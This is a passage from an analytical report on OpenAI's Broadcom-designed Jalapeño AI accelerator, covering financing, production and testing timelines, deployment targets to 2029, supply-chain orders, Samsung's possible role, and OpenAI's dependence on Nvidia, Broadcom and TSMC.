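Lenders' willingness to lend without Broadcom's backing is better evidence of demand than Broadcom's own forecasts. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing capacity soon, partly because investors in the first deal accepted $4.5 billion of debt without that backing. This unsupported debt was only 13 percent of the first deal, but it rose to $18 billion, or 30 percent, in the structure Bloomberg reported for the second, which suggests that investors had become more confident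 in Anthropic. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, much faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI would also be offering lenders a new chip with no resale market. If its loan goes ahead, the size and interest rate of the unsupported part will indicate how much investors trust OpenAI itself.

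## Production and deployment so far

By early December 2026, OpenAI had tested working Jalapeño chips and planned to install a limited number of systems before the end of the year. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has named a data center where Jalapeño already serves customers. OpenAI is still negotiating the largest single installation reported, 300 megawatts at a site in Texas. Large shipments of the chip are not due until late 2027.

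### What exists now

In late August, Shan and colleagues saw engineering samples, which are used for testing. OpenAI was continuing production qualification, which checks whether chips from the production line will work reliably for years. It was also collecting reliability data with data center partners and expected to continue until January 2027. Its partners include neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. Some Jalapeño racks are therefore probably already running at partners' sites, but only for testing.

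Such tests take months because good chips rarely fail. If OpenAI runs ten racks, or 1,280 accelerators, for five months and 1 percent of accelerators fail each year, it will see about five failures. A test of that size is enough to reveal a serious defect, but not to reliably distinguish a 1 percent annual failure rate from a 2 percent one.

Tan's statement in September that shipments had begun is compatible with this, since he may have meant samples and early production chips.

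OpenAI told Axios that it expected "a limited number" of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027. That would meet the announced start in the second half of 2026 but could be a tiny part of the program. Ten pairs of racks, for example, draw 1.6 megawatts, or 0.016 percent of the 10 gigawatts.

An early report about memory implied a much larger initial deployment. According to Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026), a Korean newspaper wrote in March that Samsung would supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 in the second half of the year. Each Jalapeño has 1,728 gigabits, so this would be enough for about 460,000 accelerators, or almost 0.6 gigawatts. OpenAI needed far fewer in 2026. The figure was a maximum, and some of the memory may be for chips that TSMC will make in 2027. If Samsung delivers all of it, OpenAI will have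 almost half the memory it needs for the 1.3 gigawatts it has committed to deploy that year.

### Why most of the chips come late in 2027

In August, Shan and colleagues expected production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the year's output coming at the end. *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 新浪财经, reports that a source gave The Information a similar schedule in December, so the expected schedule seems to have held since August.

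The new stepping probably explains much of the wait. Suppose B0 came back from the factory in October and OpenAI needed three months to test it. Full production would then start in January 2027. Making the wafers and packaging the chips would take about six months, and assembling, shipping and installing the racks perhaps three more. The first large batch would enter service around October 2027. OpenAI could save time by ordering B0 wafers before testing ends, but might have to scrap them if it found a fault.

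This late increase makes the 2027 commitment harder to meet. The 1.3 gigawatts correspond to about a million accelerators. If half of them leave the factory in the last three months of the year, OpenAI and its partners will have to install about 45 pairs of racks a day to keep up. Many accelerators would probably not be running until early 2028, so OpenAI would have well under 1.3 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2027. The late schedule also suggests that Tan's figure was for the calendar year, not Broadcom's fiscal year.

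OpenAI's next goal is much smaller, at 100 megawatts, or 625 pairs of racks. Shan and colleagues think the obstacles will mostly be in hardware: how many chips the suppliers can make, and how well OpenAI and its partners can install, monitor and repair them.

### The first large site

On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data center it would lease from SB Energy. The developer is majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, adds that the site is near Austin and has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, with one building of about 300 megawatts and another of 450. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Information's sources said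 OpenAI was also discussing other Jalapeño projects.

If all 300 megawatts went to the racks, the building would hold 1,875 pairs with 240,000 accelerators. That capacity is almost a quarter of the 2027 commitment and 3 percent of the whole program.

The site is very likely the one in Milam County, northeast of Austin, that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, which draws on satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings, listed it in July as under construction, with no computing equipment running. OpenAI says the partners plan to build new power generation for it, which should reduce the risk that halls are finished before power is available. Satellite images will show when the buildings and cooling equipment are complete, but not whose chips are inside, so outsiders will have to rely on the companies to learn when Jalapeño enters service.

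SB Energy is trying to borrow billions of dollars to construct the Texas building, and lenders have discussed interest rates in the high teens. One of the buildings for Anthropic's chips has a loan at 7.75 percent. If SB Energy borrowed as much per gigawatt as was borrowed for Anthropic's sites, its loan would be about $3.2 billion. At 18 percent instead of 7.75, it would pay roughly $330 million more in interest each year, or about $1,400 for every accelerator in the building. SB Energy would presumably pass much of this on to OpenAI in the rent, which over five years could offset much of OpenAI's savings from using a cheaper chip. The parties had not agreed on a final rate. Broadcom had considered supporting the loan, according to Faisal, but it was unclear whether it was still involved.

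*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a separate and much larger lease from August. The campus's 10-gigawatt capacity matches that of the Broadcom program only by coincidence, and OpenAI has not said that it will fill the campus with its own chips.

### Nine gigawatts in two years

If about 1 gigawatt is running by the end of 2027, OpenAI will have to add the other 9 in 2028 and 2029, an average of 4.5 gigawatts a year. At that rate, it would install 77 pairs of racks a day and fill a building the size of the one in Texas every 24 days.

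The average is 375 megawatts a month, but installation cannot reach that rate immediately. If OpenAI installed 200 megawatts in January 2028 and increased the monthly amount steadily, it would have to reach 550 megawatts a month by December 2029. Delays would require a faster increase. Starting in April 2028 would raise the average by 14 percent, to about 430 megawatts a month, and starting in July would raise it by a third, to 500.

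Broadcom's guidance implies about 20 gigawatts of chips for all its customers in 2028, so making 4.5 gigawatts a year for OpenAI is plausible. Finding enough finished buildings with power will probably be harder. Shan and colleagues compare the power draw of a pair of Jalapeño racks to that of a "double-wide" GB300 rack. OpenAI could therefore probably put Jalapeños in some halls it had planned for Nvidia's systems, though they would need twice the floor space and a different layout. Each converted hall would also leave less room for Nvidia's chips.

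### What OpenAI must order, and when

Each year at this rate would require about 3.6 million accelerators, 22 million HBM4 stacks, 72,000 wafers for the compute dies and 280,000 Broadcom switch chips. It would also require 900,000 AMD server processors for the host racks. Suppliers need orders for these parts long before the racks arrive.

The table works backwards from two dates, assuming that a site takes two years to build, that memory makers allocate their output about 15 months before the racks start operating, and that chips take nine months from the start of wafer processing to service.

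| Step | For racks starting work in January 2028 | For racks starting work in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the site begins | January 2026 | December 2027 |
| Memory supply agreed | October 2026 | September 2028 |
| Wafers enter the factory | April 2027 | March 2029 |
| Finished chips go into racks | October 2027 | September 2029 |

On these assumptions, developers should already be building the sites for 2028, including the Texas site. Construction of the sites for the last racks can start as late as the end of 2027. OpenAI may have secured parts for more than the 1.3 gigawatts it is known to have committed to.

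The timing also means OpenAI must order chips before it has much experience with them. Wafers for racks that start running in July 2028 must enter the factory in October 2027, just as the first large batch of Jalapeños goes into service. If a fault appears in those chips only after months of heavy use, several gigawatts of the same design could already be in production. OpenAI could wait for more evidence, but each month of delay would mean it has to install chips faster later.

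### The second and third generations

In August OpenAI wrote that its second chip was "deep in development" and its third was "taking shape". It has published no specifications or dates for either.

Jalapeño, the first chip, taped out in November 2025 and should reach large volumes in late 2027, two years later. If the second chip taped out in early 2027 and took just as long, it would reach large volumes in early 2029. It will probably take less time, because OpenAI will already have the software, the rack design and some experience of running them. If it took 18 months, it would reach that point in the second half of 2028.

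Jalapeño would therefore have to supply most of the 2028 installations. By the end of that year the design would be three years old, while Nvidia plans to release two more generations, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Waiting for the second chip would give OpenAI better hardware but push even more of the 10 gigawatts into 2029. The third chip will probably come too late to contribute much before the deadline.

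### What Samsung might do

Samsung may be involved in later chips. On 9 September 2026, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean office, spoke of progress with Samsung on "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* interpreted this as meaning that Samsung would make some of OpenAI's accelerators alongside TSMC.

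OpenAI's Korean office played down Kim's remark a day later. It said Kim had been referring to the existing relationship, including a letter of intent from October 2025, and that it had "nothing new to announce", according to Yang's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. Samsung would not discuss its customers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Deepens Samsung Partnership Around Next-Gen AI Chips* (2026) notes that the website SamMobile reported a manufacturing deal, but OpenAI has not confirmed one.

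Samsung could do three quite different jobs for a future chip, and each would take work from different companies:

| Job | Who does it for Jalapeño | Who would lose work to Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging the compute die | TSMC | TSMC |
| Supplying high-bandwidth memory | Samsung, according to press reports | Other memory makers |
| Turning OpenAI's architecture into a physical layout | Broadcom | Broadcom |

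The evidence is strongest for memory. In 2025 Samsung described itself as OpenAI's "strategic memory partner" and said OpenAI could need up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. At that rate, the HBM for all 10 gigawatts of custom chips would take roughly two months to produce, so the letter of intent must cover much more than Jalapeño and its successors. Joint research could also involve memory. Each HBM4 stack sits on a small logic chip, which a memory maker can adapt to one customer's accelerator, and Samsung has the factories to make both the memory and the logic chip.

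Manufacturing the accelerator at Samsung would be a larger change. TSMC and Samsung have different design rules, so engineers would have to redo the physical layout and tape out a separate version. If OpenAI used both manufacturers for the same chip, Broadcom might gain work, since someone would have to produce both layouts. Samsung may also have little room, as *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) describes its factories for other companies' chips as running out of capacity. According to a Korean report cited in *OpenAI自研AI芯片再进一步* (张), it was too early to infer a manufacturing order because nobody had disclosed a process or volume.

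There is no direct evidence that Samsung will take over Broadcom's design work. Samsung has a division that designs chips, and "research" could include chip design, but Kim did not mention Broadcom. Even if OpenAI changed its design partner, the October 2025 agreement would reserve the networking in the program's racks for Broadcom.

### Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras

The Broadcom program is one of several large supply agreements that OpenAI has announced:

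| Supplier | Announced capacity | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts (letter of intent, September 2025) | Second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts (October 2025) | Second half of 2026 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts (October 2025) | Second half of 2026 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 gigawatts (January 2026) | 2026, in stages through 2028 |

These are plans, and the Nvidia figure in particular may no longer match what OpenAI will buy, because it comes from a letter of intent, not an order. OpenAI (2025) said the first gigawatt of AMD's chips would be the MI450, with later generations to follow. AMD sells GPUs, which OpenAI can use for training as well as inference. Cerebras makes wafer-sized accelerators with a large amount of very fast on-chip memory, and OpenAI wants them for quick answers. Jalapeño's low latency lets it compete directly for that work, so of the three suppliers,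 Cerebras probably has the most to lose if Jalapeño succeeds.

Nvidia remains OpenAI's most important supplier. In August OpenAI wrote that it would keep using chips from Nvidia and other suppliers on a large scale to train and run models. Nvidia has also agreed to provide up to $105 billion of credit support for OpenAI's lease at a large SB Energy campus in southern Ohio, according to Faisal. This is probably the campus OpenAI leased in August. Because Nvidia is backing a lease on this scale, it very likely expects the site to use its chips.

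### Trading Nvidia for Broadcom

OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, according to Faisal. Its own chips account for close to none of its capacity at present. They will account for a third of the planned total if OpenAI completes the Broadcom program, or about 4 percent if it installs only the 1.3 gigawatts it has committed to.

Even a third would leave OpenAI dependent on outside GPUs for training. It would help more with inference, where OpenAI could move work between its own chips and other companies' as prices and supply change. The chip may also help OpenAI negotiate with Nvidia even before it is made in large volumes, because OpenAI now has a working alternative. That leverage is weaker while OpenAI needs every accelerator it can get.

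OpenAI depends more on Broadcom for its own chips than on Nvidia for GPUs, because it can replace some Nvidia GPUs with AMD's, but nobody else can deliver Jalapeño. Broadcom does the physical design, sells the network and may have to support the loans. A new partner could not help much before the deadline. If OpenAI hired one now and took 16 months to reach tape-out, as it did with Jalapeño, it would get there in spring 2028 and reach large volumes in 2030. OpenAI could move faster only if it has already started a later chip with another company.

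OpenAI and Broadcom depend on each other more equally than OpenAI and Nvidia do. Nvidia can sell a GPU that OpenAI doesn't want to another customer, but Broadcom has no other buyer for a chip that OpenAI designed. OpenAI also keeps the architecture and software, which it could take to another design company for a later generation. Broadcom's advantage is that it decides how to divide scarce parts among its customers, which include OpenAI's rivals Google, Anthropic and Meta.

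The custom chip does little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on TSMC. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin are made on the same 3-nanometer process and both need TSMC's packaging, so a long stoppage at TSMC would interrupt the supply of both. Moving some production to Samsung would reduce that risk, but only if OpenAI had designed a chip for Samsung's process well in advance.
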